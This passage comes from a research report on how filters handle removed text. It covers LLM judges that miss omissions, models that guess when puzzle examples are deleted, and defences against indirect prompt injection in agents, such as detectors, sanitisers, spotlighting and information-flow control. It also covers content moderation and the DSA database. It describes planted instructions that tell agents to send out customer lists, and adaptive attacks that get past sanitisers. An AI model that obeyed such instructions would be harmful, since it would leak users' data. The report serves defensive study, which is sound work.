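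The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct version and one flawed version. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score:

(pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Eight versions of a language model judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Guessing would score 0.5. A judge from a different model family showed the same gap.

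Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in normal use, where there is no correct version of the note to compare. When the best of the eight was given one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Human reviewers may not share this particular weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

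Partial deletions were the hardest to detect. The best judge scored 0.69 when every trace of a fact was gone and 0.53 when the note still stated it elsewhere. Such leftovers are common. The researchers made 126 attempts to remove a fact from a note completely, and 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A filter that deletes single passages is likely to have both problems.

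### Checking against a list

Rewording the judge's instructions or polling it several times did not produce a usable detector, but changing the task helped. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checks whether the note contains each one. On held-out test pairs, this raised the score on omissions to 0.786, while the best of the eight original judges scored between 0.53 and 0.65 in different runs.

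The team's explanation is close to the attention hypothesis. The question "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives a judge something specific to look up, unlike "is anything missing?" A plain judge that received the list but still gave one overall score improved only from 0.570 to 0.634, about a third of the way to 0.786. More reasoning without a list raised the plain judge's result to 0.670.

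The repair only partly works. One version of the procedure flagged any note missing a fact graded as critical. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of perfect ones. A judge given a single long prompt to list and check the facts itself caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Neither method reliably caught omissions when the note repeated the fact elsewhere.

Both methods depend on the transcript, which is an independent record of what the note should contain. If the judge had to make its list from the note, the list would include only the facts still in it. Anyone who receives silently filtered text has the same problem. General knowledge can replace part of the record, since a model may know that a medical note should mention allergies. But the model can't tell from general knowledge that a forum thread once had a sixth post, although a numbered list of the posts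 could show this.

### Guessing from what remains

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested what models do when they need the missing text to answer a question. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In each puzzle, the solver sees sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then has to translate new ones. The examples contain everything the solver needs.

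The researchers deleted one example from each puzzle without marking the gap. They did this once at random and once by choosing the example j with the highest damage score:

D(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one question depends on a single example. In one puzzle, for instance, only the third example contains *hoti*, the Pali word for "is", and two questions depend on it.

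Three models then attempted the puzzles, with instructions to use only the text and to answer "N/A" where it was insufficient. In a separate test, the same models saw each damaged puzzle beside the original and its answers, and judged whether those answers could still be worked out. The table compares the two tests for the targeted deletions. The last column excludes puzzles on which the model also abstained when nothing was missing.

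| Model | Damaged puzzles judged unsolvable, original in view | New abstentions when solving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23 of 46 | 0 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 46 | 11 of 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 of 46 | 2 of 53 |

The models recognised many of the gaps when they had a record of the full puzzle, but seldom acted on them without one. The comparison isn't exact, because the judging prompt told the models that a puzzle had changed. Claude abstained more often than the others, but it did so almost as often after random deletions (10 times) as after targeted ones, so its abstentions depended little on whether the missing example mattered.

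Some answers were still correct. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion. Majmudar and Filatova can't say whether the models remembered published solutions or inferred the missing words from related ones, and their word-based score doesn't rule out such inference. Either way, a correct answer is poor evidence that the text supported it, and a user can't easily tell a lucky or remembered answer from one based on the text.

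*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models that reason at length also fail on unanswerable questions, even though either a refusal or a clear expression of doubt counts as correct.

### What a removal notice can change

Fox and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't add placeholders to a faulty note without already knowing where the gap is, which is what the evaluator is trying to find. A safety filter has that information when it deletes something, so it can leave a line such as "post removed". The reader can then read that line instead of inferring a gap from the surrounding text, which may be impossible. Some defences for AI agents leave such placeholders.

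The notice doesn't restore the removed content. In the forum thread, it would show a model that the warning in the seventh post may refer to something removed, but not which two cleaning products to keep apart. Similarly, a note that the third Pali example is gone wouldn't supply the word for "is".

It is unknown how much a notice would reduce guessing, and none of these experiments used a safety filter. AbsenceBench's placeholders helped models that still had the original document, so the 35.7% improvement can't be assumed to apply to a reader who has only the filtered text. The puzzle study never marked the gaps where it deleted examples. Its altered puzzles are public, so another team could put a notice where each deleted example was and count how often models still guess.

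A notice might also make a model too cautious. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a prompt warning a model that information may be missing and telling it to answer "I don't know" as soon as its reasoning depends on a missing value. A model that gave that answer at every placeholder would miss many good answers, since according to the damage score, 7 of the 53 puzzles remain solvable whichever example is deleted. Including the topic of the removed text in the notice would help a model judge whether it needs that text to answer the question, though for some material even the topic may reveal too much.

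## Filtering what an AI agent reads

An agent may guess wrongly if it misses part of a document, but reading everything exposes it to instructions from attackers. Attackers can plant these instructions in web pages, emails and other material that an agent's tools fetch, which is called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that the model may mistake such data for instructions, then leak the user's files or act with the user's credentials.

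Some of these attacks still work on recent models. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Although Haiku resisted most attacks, it completed only 52.6% of its tasks when under attack, compared with 75.0% normally. Both are small, cheap models, so the strongest agents may do better.

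A developer can block any input that looks suspicious, cut out the suspicious part, or mark untrusted text and pass it on. Software can also track where each piece of data came from and restrict what that data may influence.

### Blocking the whole input

A blocking filter withholds any tool result that it flags. Such detectors are the easiest defence to adopt, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), because they need no change to the agent or its model. But the agent loses the whole email or web page if the filter flags a single planted sentence or raises a false alarm.

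Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, measured this loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack scenarios. A blocking detector stopped every attack, but it also reduced the share of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed when not under attack from 69.1% to 7.2%.

One reason is that an agent reads many tool results in the course of a task. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless results, independently of one another, the chance that a task with n results escapes a false alarm is

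(1 − f)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly deletes 1% of harmless results, a task with ten harmless results has a 90% chance of keeping them all. If it wrongly deletes 20%, the chance is only 11%. The higher rate is realistic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that detectors at their default thresholds flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs. When the researchers raised the thresholds to bring false alarms down to 1%, almost every injected output got through.

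The same study shows that a good benchmark score may mean little. At the same 1% rate of false alarms, a detector called PIGuard caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but almost none in AgentDojo. Detectors built for agents showed the opposite pattern. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) suggests one way a good score can mislead. It examined detectors that read a model's internal activity and score 0.93 to 0.98 in the usual tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple statistics about the conversation scored 0.91 to 0.98, mostly because they reveal how far the conversation has progressed. A detector can therefore do well by learning when attacks tend to arrive in the test.

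### False alarms from ordinary words

Detectors also react to single words, much as hate-speech filters react to the names of groups. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure this, which they call over-defence. They ranked words by frequency in harmless text and in known attacks, then calculated

Δr(w) = R_harmless(w) − R_attack(w)

where R is the rank of word w and rank 1 is the most frequent word. A large difference means that the word is much more prominent in attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, which left 113. Li and Liu then had a model write 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one of these words, a third with two and a third with three. A typical harmless use is a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning.

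All four open-source detectors Li and Liu tested classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly, when guessing would get 50%. To fix the problem in their own detector, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and added them to the training data.

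Newer filters raise far fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several general safety filters in September on NotInject, which contains only harmless sentences. Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and two other filters flagged nothing. But this test can't measure how many attacks a filter misses, and Li and Liu had already found that two filters with few false alarms missed too many real attacks.

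### Cutting out the suspect text

A sanitiser removes only the planted instruction from an email, so the agent can use the rest. Researchers published three such tools in 2025, each with a different method.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to check whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. A program then finds the copied words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them.

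Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite the data an agent reads, leaving out injected instructions. The filter also reads the user's request, which helps it judge which instructions belong in the data. Without the request, the filter stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark by deleting everything that resembled an instruction, including legitimate ones.

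CommandSans uses a much smaller classifier that decides, token by token, whether the text is an instruction to an AI. It leaves instructions meant for people in place, such as a request in an email that John post his application form. Das and colleagues chose a model that can't follow instructions, because an attacker could otherwise hijack the filter.

The table shows each tool's results on AgentDojo, as reported by its developers. "Before" means without the defence, and both measures come from runs under attack.

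| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, before | After | Tasks completed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 54.5% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 72.0% |
| DataFilter | 42.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 72.4% |
| CommandSans | 34.7% | 3.5% | 46.9% | 63.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because PromptArmor protected an agent running on GPT-4.1, the other two tools protected agents running on GPT-4o, and the attacks differed. But all three tools stopped nearly all the attacks and let the agent finish more of its work.

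These filters also delete some harmless text. Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor wrongly flagged only 0.56% of clean tool results. But when Wang and colleagues tested it without attacks, the agent's task success fell from 81.4% to 72.2%, which they attribute to unnecessary deletions. DataFilter lowered task success to 79.4% in the same test. Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor with a modified prompt because its code wasn't public, so their version may have performed worse than the original.

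PromptArmor depends heavily on the quality of its underlying model. With the smallest version of Qwen3 as the filter, it wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results. Letting that model reason first reduced the false alarms but made it miss 75.7% of the contaminated results.

Business documents may be harder to clean than the benchmarks suggest. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that a tool like CommandSans could mistake the "shall" of a contract, or a phrase like "management directs", for a command to an AI. This is only a hypothesis, and Das and colleagues found no significant loss of task success on the benchmarks they used.

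Most of these tools remove text silently. *CausalArmor* (2026) instructs its sanitiser to return only the cleaned text, without explanation. Wang and colleagues trained DataFilter to stop abruptly if the remaining text does, because early versions sometimes made up an ending after deleting an injection. An invented ending would be worse than a silent cut because the agent would take it for part of the original text.

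*SPILLWAY* (November 2026) leaves placeholders where it removes text. Its fixed rules replace forged system or user messages and any text that addresses the agent about its task. They also replace any claim in the data that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account.

All these results depend on how hard the attacker tries. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against a program that improves its attacks by trial and error, and only 0.34% succeeded. Wang and colleagues report on a stronger method, in which a leading language model that knows the defence keeps revising the attack. It succeeded in 93% of cases against PromptArmor and 83% against DataFilter. They call this an unrealistic worst case, but it means a developer can't rely on a sanitiser alone when an agent can do serious damage.

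### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Keegan Hines and colleagues, proposes a method that keeps all of the text. Spotlighting changes untrusted text to signal its source to the model. The developer can put delimiters around the text, insert a special mark throughout it, or encode it. *RAISED* (2026) describes how delimiters work in practice. The developer gives the model a standing instruction that tool outputs will appear between « and » and that it must not follow instructions inside them. Software then wraps every tool result in those signs.

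Microsoft says that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50% to below 2% in the original experiments. Delimiters had a much smaller effect in later tests. They cut the rate from 42.2% to 32.1% for one strong attack in Wang's tests on AgentDojo, and only from 54.5% to 51.5% in tests by Shi and colleagues. Delimiters change the text less than the other two spotlighting options, which may explain part of the difference.

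*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests another part of the explanation. Gemini's developers inserted a special token into emails at fixed intervals and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack. If so, a label that leaves those words intact may protect the model much less. The inserted tokens also roughly doubled the length of the untrusted text.

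In *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), software numbers the user's instruction and each line of the data, and the model has to give the number of any instruction it carries out. A program can then tell which parts of the answer respond to the user's instruction.

### A commercial filter with an annotate-only setting

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter for applications built on its cloud service, lets developers choose between "annotate" and "block". The filter returns two values for each type of attack, "detected" and "filtered". If "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, the filter found something suspicious and let it through. Microsoft advises developers who get false positives to switch to "annotate", which logs the detection without removing anything.

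These annotations go to the developer's software, which can log them, alert someone or pass a warning to the model. A separate setting uses spotlighting to mark documents for the model itself by converting them to base-64 encoding. This setting is off by default and makes documents longer, and the encoding sometimes comes up in the model's replies when users haven't asked about it.

According to Microsoft's overview of its guardrails, developers can use "annotate" on its own for models, but "annotate and block" is the only choice for agents built with its agent service. Spotlighting isn't available for those agents either. The agent features are still in preview, so this may change. When a control blocks something in the service's test environment, Microsoft shows the developer a message saying which risk the filter detected and at what stage.

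### Tracking where data came from

With marking, the model still decides whether to heed the mark. Origin tracking puts the decision in ordinary software. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a system, called FIDES. Software labels every piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, takes the combined label

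ℓ(context) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

where ⊔ gives U if any of the labels is U. Before each tool call that has consequences, a program checks the label and refuses the call if the context is untrusted. The agent may have read a planted instruction and decided to obey it, but it can't carry it out.

A second set of labels protects secrets by recording who may read each item. Only people allowed to read every item may read something based on all of them. *Flowsh* (2026), a system for agents that work through a command line, describes a corresponding rule that lets data leave only if every recipient may read it.

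Applied strictly, these rules would stop an agent from sending anything after it had read one outside email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can use a tool to send the variable's contents to the user's manager without reading them. If the task requires information from the text, the main model can query a second model that has no tools. Costa and colleagues also describe limiting that model's answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction.

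*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this division of labour to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. CaMeL, another system from 2025, also uses it. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call against the origin of its data. Das and colleagues report that it completes 67–77% of tasks securely.

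The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The team counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and none against any agent with the rules. This is a stronger result than any sanitiser can offer, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The labels must be correct, however. The team labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a developer can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

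FIDES fails many banking and messaging tasks, though some of these failures reflect the model's mistakes. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid.

An attacker can still influence the second model. Costa and colleagues point out that one malicious email could make that model return an empty summary of several emails. The user would lose the contents of the other emails without any sign that they were missing.

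### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. One supplier emails an invoice for €8,400, due on Friday, with a genuine notice that its bank account has changed. The company still has the old account on file. Before the email arrives, an attacker adds an instruction telling AI agents to send the company's customer list to an outside address.

The planted instruction is dangerous, but it is also evidence. Suppose 2% of emails announcing new bank details are fraudulent, and the filter flags 30% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the genuine ones. The probability that a flagged notice is fraudulent is then

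(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.38

A flag raises the probability of fraud from 2% to 38%, which is more than enough to justify calling the supplier. In this case the notice is genuine, so the call would confirm it.

If the filter silently removes the planted instruction, the agent reads an ordinary invoice with a new account number. It has no reason to suspect tampering and may update the account. That is correct here, but the agent would do the same if the attacker had also replaced the account number. If the filter removes the notice as well, as SPILLWAY's rule would, the agent sees no mention of a new account, so it pays the old one and reports that it has paid the invoice. The experiments on missing text suggest that a model is unlikely to notice either gap.

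A placeholder could say that the filter removed text addressed to an AI system and give the reference number 4127. The agent can't obey an instruction it never reads, but it can infer that someone may have interfered with the email, hold the payment, and ask a colleague to look up the number. If the filter also replaced the notice of a changed account, giving the reason would matter even more. "Text removed" would leave the agent guessing, but from "claim of a changed account removed" it would know not to pay the old account until someone has checked, even though it wouldn't know the new account number.

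The agent has the most information when it receives the full text with a label. It can read the new account number, see that the suspicious passage concerns the customer list and not the payment, and explain this to a colleague. But it might also follow the passage and send the customer list. Origin tracking could prevent that by blocking an agent that has read the email from sending data or making payments, but the agent would then need someone's approval to pay even a genuine invoice.

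Hiding the email in a variable does not fully solve this problem. FIDES's basic rule protects the agent's choice of tool but not the tool's inputs, so the agent could send money to whatever account the email lists without reading the email. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter rule can require trusted inputs too. That seems essential for payments, where the agent could then use a new account number only if it came from a trusted source.

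If the filter quarantines the email, the agent learns only that a message from this supplier is being held. A reviewer reads the whole message, phones the supplier on a number already on file, updates the account and releases the invoice. This gives the most reliable answer, but the payment will be late if nobody reviews the message before Friday. *ClawGuard* (2026) includes a similar step for risky actions, since its basic rules either deny an action or queue it.

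For this email, the best default seems to be to replace the planted instruction with a placeholder that explains the removal, and to keep the original in quarantine for a reviewer. The agent can decide that someone should call the supplier without reading the instruction. However, none of these studies compares silent removal with a placeholder on the same tasks, so it is uncertain how often real agents would use the placeholder's information well.

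### Objections to labels and placeholders

The main objection to a label is that the agent still reads the attack. In the worst-case test reported by Wang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 99% of the time against an agent that used spotlighting. *SPILLWAY* reports that even when a separate safeguard stops a model from doing damage, a model that has read an injection keeps working for the attacker and neglects the user's task. These findings are a good reason to show the full text only to a person or a model without tools.

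An attacker can also forge labels and placeholders by imitating the filter's own notices, to make it seem that an email is safe or that something is missing. A label written as ordinary text in the email body offers no protection against this. Software can instead keep the label in a separate field that the sender can't write to, as Microsoft does with "detected" and "filtered" and FIDES does with its trust labels. SPILLWAY removes forged messages and gives the user's authority only to the user's first message. Reference numbers also help, because software can check each one against the filter's log and delete any placeholder that has no entry.

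A placeholder might also tell attackers what the filter caught, for instance if the agent quotes it in a reply. In the red-team test of CommandSans, expert attackers could see exactly which passages the filter had removed and revise their emails accordingly. Their attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time with the filter off and 2.8% with it on. They found only two distinct ways past the filter, and the developers closed one by retraining it. The test had no comparison group of attackers who couldn't see the removals, so it can't show how much the feedback helped.

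Attackers can often see whether an attack has worked, even when the filter removes text silently. The program that Shi's team used against PromptArmor learns from these results. A developer can still limit what a placeholder reveals by using a few broad reasons for removal and random reference numbers, and by stopping the agent from copying placeholders into outgoing messages. The developer can keep the exact passage, the filter's score and the rule that matched in a log that the agent can't open.

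Keeping the log out of the agent's view also prevents the agent from reading the planted instruction there, and prevents a hijacked agent from altering the record. *CodeSentinel* (2026), which protects coding agents, by default cleans only the copy that the model reads and leaves the original files unchanged. SPILLWAY keeps a list of everything its instruction rules remove. If its safeguard refuses a recipient or other target that appears in the removed text, the refusal stands without a second check. A filter that permanently deleted the text would lose this protection. Microsoft warned in March 2026 that without proper logging, attempts to access sensitive information can go unnoticed. How long to keep such logs and who may read them are questions for auditors.

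Finally, blocking and quarantine let anyone who can send an email interrupt the agent's work. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, a GPT-4o agent with a blocking detector completed none of its tasks under attack, while one with CommandSans completed about 69%. Human review is slow, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who approve too many actions grow tired of checking them. A placeholder lets the agent continue with the other invoices while a reviewer deals with the one that needs attention.

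## Removing or labelling posts and chatbot answers for human readers

A person who knows that a post is missing can appeal, complain or look for a copy elsewhere. Whether they know depends on how the platform handled the post and whether they are its author, a potential reader or someone studying it later.

| Treatment | What the author learns | What the audience learns | What later researchers can find |
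|---|---|---|---|
| Silent takedown | That the post is gone, if they check | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone made a copy |
| Takedown with a notice | The reason | That something is missing, if there is a placeholder | Where the post was, but not its text |
| Reduced visibility | Often only that fewer people respond | Nothing | The post, but not that the platform hid it |
| Warning label | The verdict | The post and the verdict | Both |
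| Reader-written note | The objection and its evidence | The post and the objection | Both |

Reduced visibility means the platform ranks a post lower or leaves it out of recommendations. It is the hardest treatment to detect, because the author still sees the post and can't easily tell whether the platform limited its reach or readers weren't interested.

### Warning labels

Most of the evidence on labels concerns false news, not abuse or dangerous instructions. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), a review of this research, concludes that labels reduce belief in false posts and their spread. Researchers have examined labels and corrections more than any other remedies, according to the International Panel on the Information Environment's *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), which pooled 43 studies. There is less evidence about takedowns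 and reduced visibility.

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 survey experiments, totalling 14,133 participants, to test whether people who distrust fact-checkers ignore their labels. Each participant judged true and false news posts, either with no labels or with labels on most of the false ones. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

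These are answers to survey questions, and people may share differently outside a survey. The experiments also labelled a higher proportion of false posts than fact-checkers on a large platform can.

The source of a label may matter too. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or an AI. A safety filter's label would count as an AI label unless a person had confirmed it.

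Results from live platforms are harder to interpret because companies rarely publish data from a comparison group. In Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation*, Rand considers a case where only 5% of people click through a warning to see the post behind it. The label may have had little effect even then, because people rarely click on anything in a Facebook feed.

### What labels imply about everything else

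Labels also affect how people judge posts that have none. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed American survey participants true and false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. When no headlines were labelled, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, the figure was 16.1% for those with the warning and 36.2% for those without it.

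Readers who reason this way are not necessarily being careless. If a share π of posts is false, and fact-checkers label a share c of the false posts and none of the true ones, then

P(false | no label) = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

Suppose 40% of posts are false and fact-checkers label a quarter of those. An unlabelled post then has a 33% chance of being false, so readers should trust it slightly more than before. But a reader who overestimates the fact-checkers' coverage and assumes they catch 80% of false posts will put the chance at only 12%.

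Silently deleting the same posts would also leave a feed in which 33% of posts are false. Unlike deletion, the labels remind readers that someone is checking posts, which may lead them to guess how thorough the checking is.

In another version of the experiment, some true headlines carried a label saying that they had been verified. Participants considered sharing 13.7% of the false headlines with warnings and 26.9% of those without, and the implied truth effect disappeared. A missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had been verified, because verified headlines had their own label. The drawback is that someone has to check true posts as well as false ones.

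### Notes written by readers

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post. Under this system, called Community Notes, other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ reflects how generous the user is, and fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. What remains, iₙ, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X normally publishes a note when this reaches about 0.4. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings, and iₙ stays low.

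Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed notes. They combined the histories of similar posts to estimate how each post with a published note would have spread without it. Notes reduced reposts made after the note appeared by about 46%, but total reposts over a post's lifetime by only about 11% or 12%.

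These figures differ because notes appear late. If a note prevents 46% of the reposts still to come, and that is about 11.5% of all reposts, then only about a quarter of the reposts (0.115 / 0.46) were still to come when the note appeared. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found no significant overall reduction in engagement with misleading posts and also suggested that notes came too late.

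Many posts never get a public note. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading election posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X was not showing a note to all users on 209 of them (74%). The group chose the posts itself, so the figure doesn't describe the platform as a whole, but it shows how the need for agreement can leave corrections unseen on the most divisive topics.

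Outsiders can study these failures because X publishes the notes and ratings, including notes that it never showed to ordinary readers.

### Explaining a removal to its author

Explaining a removal may stop a user from breaking the same rule again. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community and decide whether to explain their removals. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations written by people had no significant advantage over those posted by bots, so a platform may be able to get much of the benefit without having people write them.

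This evidence comes from real behaviour, but the researchers did not assign explanations at random. Moderators may have explained removals more often to people who seemed willing to learn, or in communities with clearer rules. The researchers adjusted for several such differences but couldn't rule out all of them.

### Lost evidence of war crimes

Some removed posts matter most to people who never saw them, such as criminal investigators. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of killing 33 people. The warrant relied on seven videos, most of which showed executions and had circulated on social media. It is reasonable for a filter for violent or extremist content to flag such footage, but the filter often can't distinguish a perpetrator's propaganda from a witness's record.

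In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited in its reports since 2007, mostly as evidence of serious abuses. Of 5,396 posts, 619 (11%) were gone. The Syrian Archive, a group that copies footage of the war in Syria, found that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had saved were no longer online by June 2020.

Neither figure measures how much evidence filters destroyed. Both may include videos that uploaders deleted themselves, because a dead link doesn't always show who removed the content. But both organisations could only count posts that someone had found before they disappeared. When platforms began removing extremist videos automatically, sometimes before anyone had watched them, they also removed footage that no investigator had a chance to copy.

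Since then, several organisations have worked to preserve such material. Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, also runs archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol, which sets standards for collecting online evidence so that courts can trust it. In 2023 Eurojust, the EU's judicial cooperation agency, opened a database where national authorities can store evidence of war crimes. That year, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta develop a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities.

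Archives can save only the footage their staff reach in time, but a platform still has the original when it decides to remove it. Quarantine is therefore the natural way to handle this footage. The public would no longer see a killing in their feeds, but an investigator with legal authority could still obtain the video, along with the upload time and account details that a copy may lack.

### The European database of removals

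The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give most authors a "statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop payments. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list what a statement must contain:

- the restriction, with its duration and the countries where it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone reported the content
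- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- the law or the platform rule that the content broke, with an explanation
- how the author can appeal

Platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. In January 2024 the database's format had 33 fields describing the decision. Eight were always mandatory, 11 were mandatory under certain conditions, eight were optional, and the instructions were unclear about the other six. No field covered the author's right to appeal.

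The records don't include the removed content or a way to link a record to a particular post. In the forum example, the database would show when the platform removed a text post and for what kind of violation, but not that it was the sixth post in a thread about cleaning products. Researchers can therefore count the removals, but nobody can use the database to locate them or check whether they were justified.

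Even the stated reasons are often vague. Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million records from ten days in November 2023 and found that 99.8% cited the platform's own terms, while 0.2% cited illegal content. Platforms have an incentive to cite their terms, which are the same everywhere, rather than laws that differ between countries.

The list of categories may contribute to the vagueness. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, note that platforms must choose one of 17 main categories, three of which are catch-alls. The catch-all for other violations of a platform's terms has subcategories for nudity and age-specific restrictions, which overlap with the categories for cyber violence and the protection of minors. Since every banned post breaks the platform's terms, a moderator often has no rule for choosing between two accurate descriptions.

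Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match the published rules of 31 services to these categories. The model assigned rules to this catch-all more often than to any other category, though it faced no legal risk. This is weak evidence, because only about 30% of its matches to the more specific categories agreed with a human reader's. The overlap in the list doesn't depend on the model.

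In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports. X recorded all its decisions as made without automation, although it said in its transparency report that software detected violations and sometimes acted on them. Facebook and Instagram recorded no fully automated decisions, although they described heavy use of automatic removal in their transparency reports.

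The Commission introduced common templates for transparency reports in July 2025, partly to make such comparisons easier. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million records from the second half of 2025. The table compares the two official counts of actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two counts should be nearly identical.

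| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, apart from ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

A researcher who trusted the database alone would conclude that YouTube almost never removes users' content on its own initiative, though the comparison can't show which count is right. Records can also arrive late, although the law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay". The median delay was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok, but close to zero for LinkedIn.

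The new reports also include error rates, which are easy to misread. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall for its automated moderation. Both can be roughly true, because nearly all posts are harmless and a system that lets them through will almost always be right. For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall, which would mean that its system missed nearly every violation, though YouTube may have used an unusual definition of recall.

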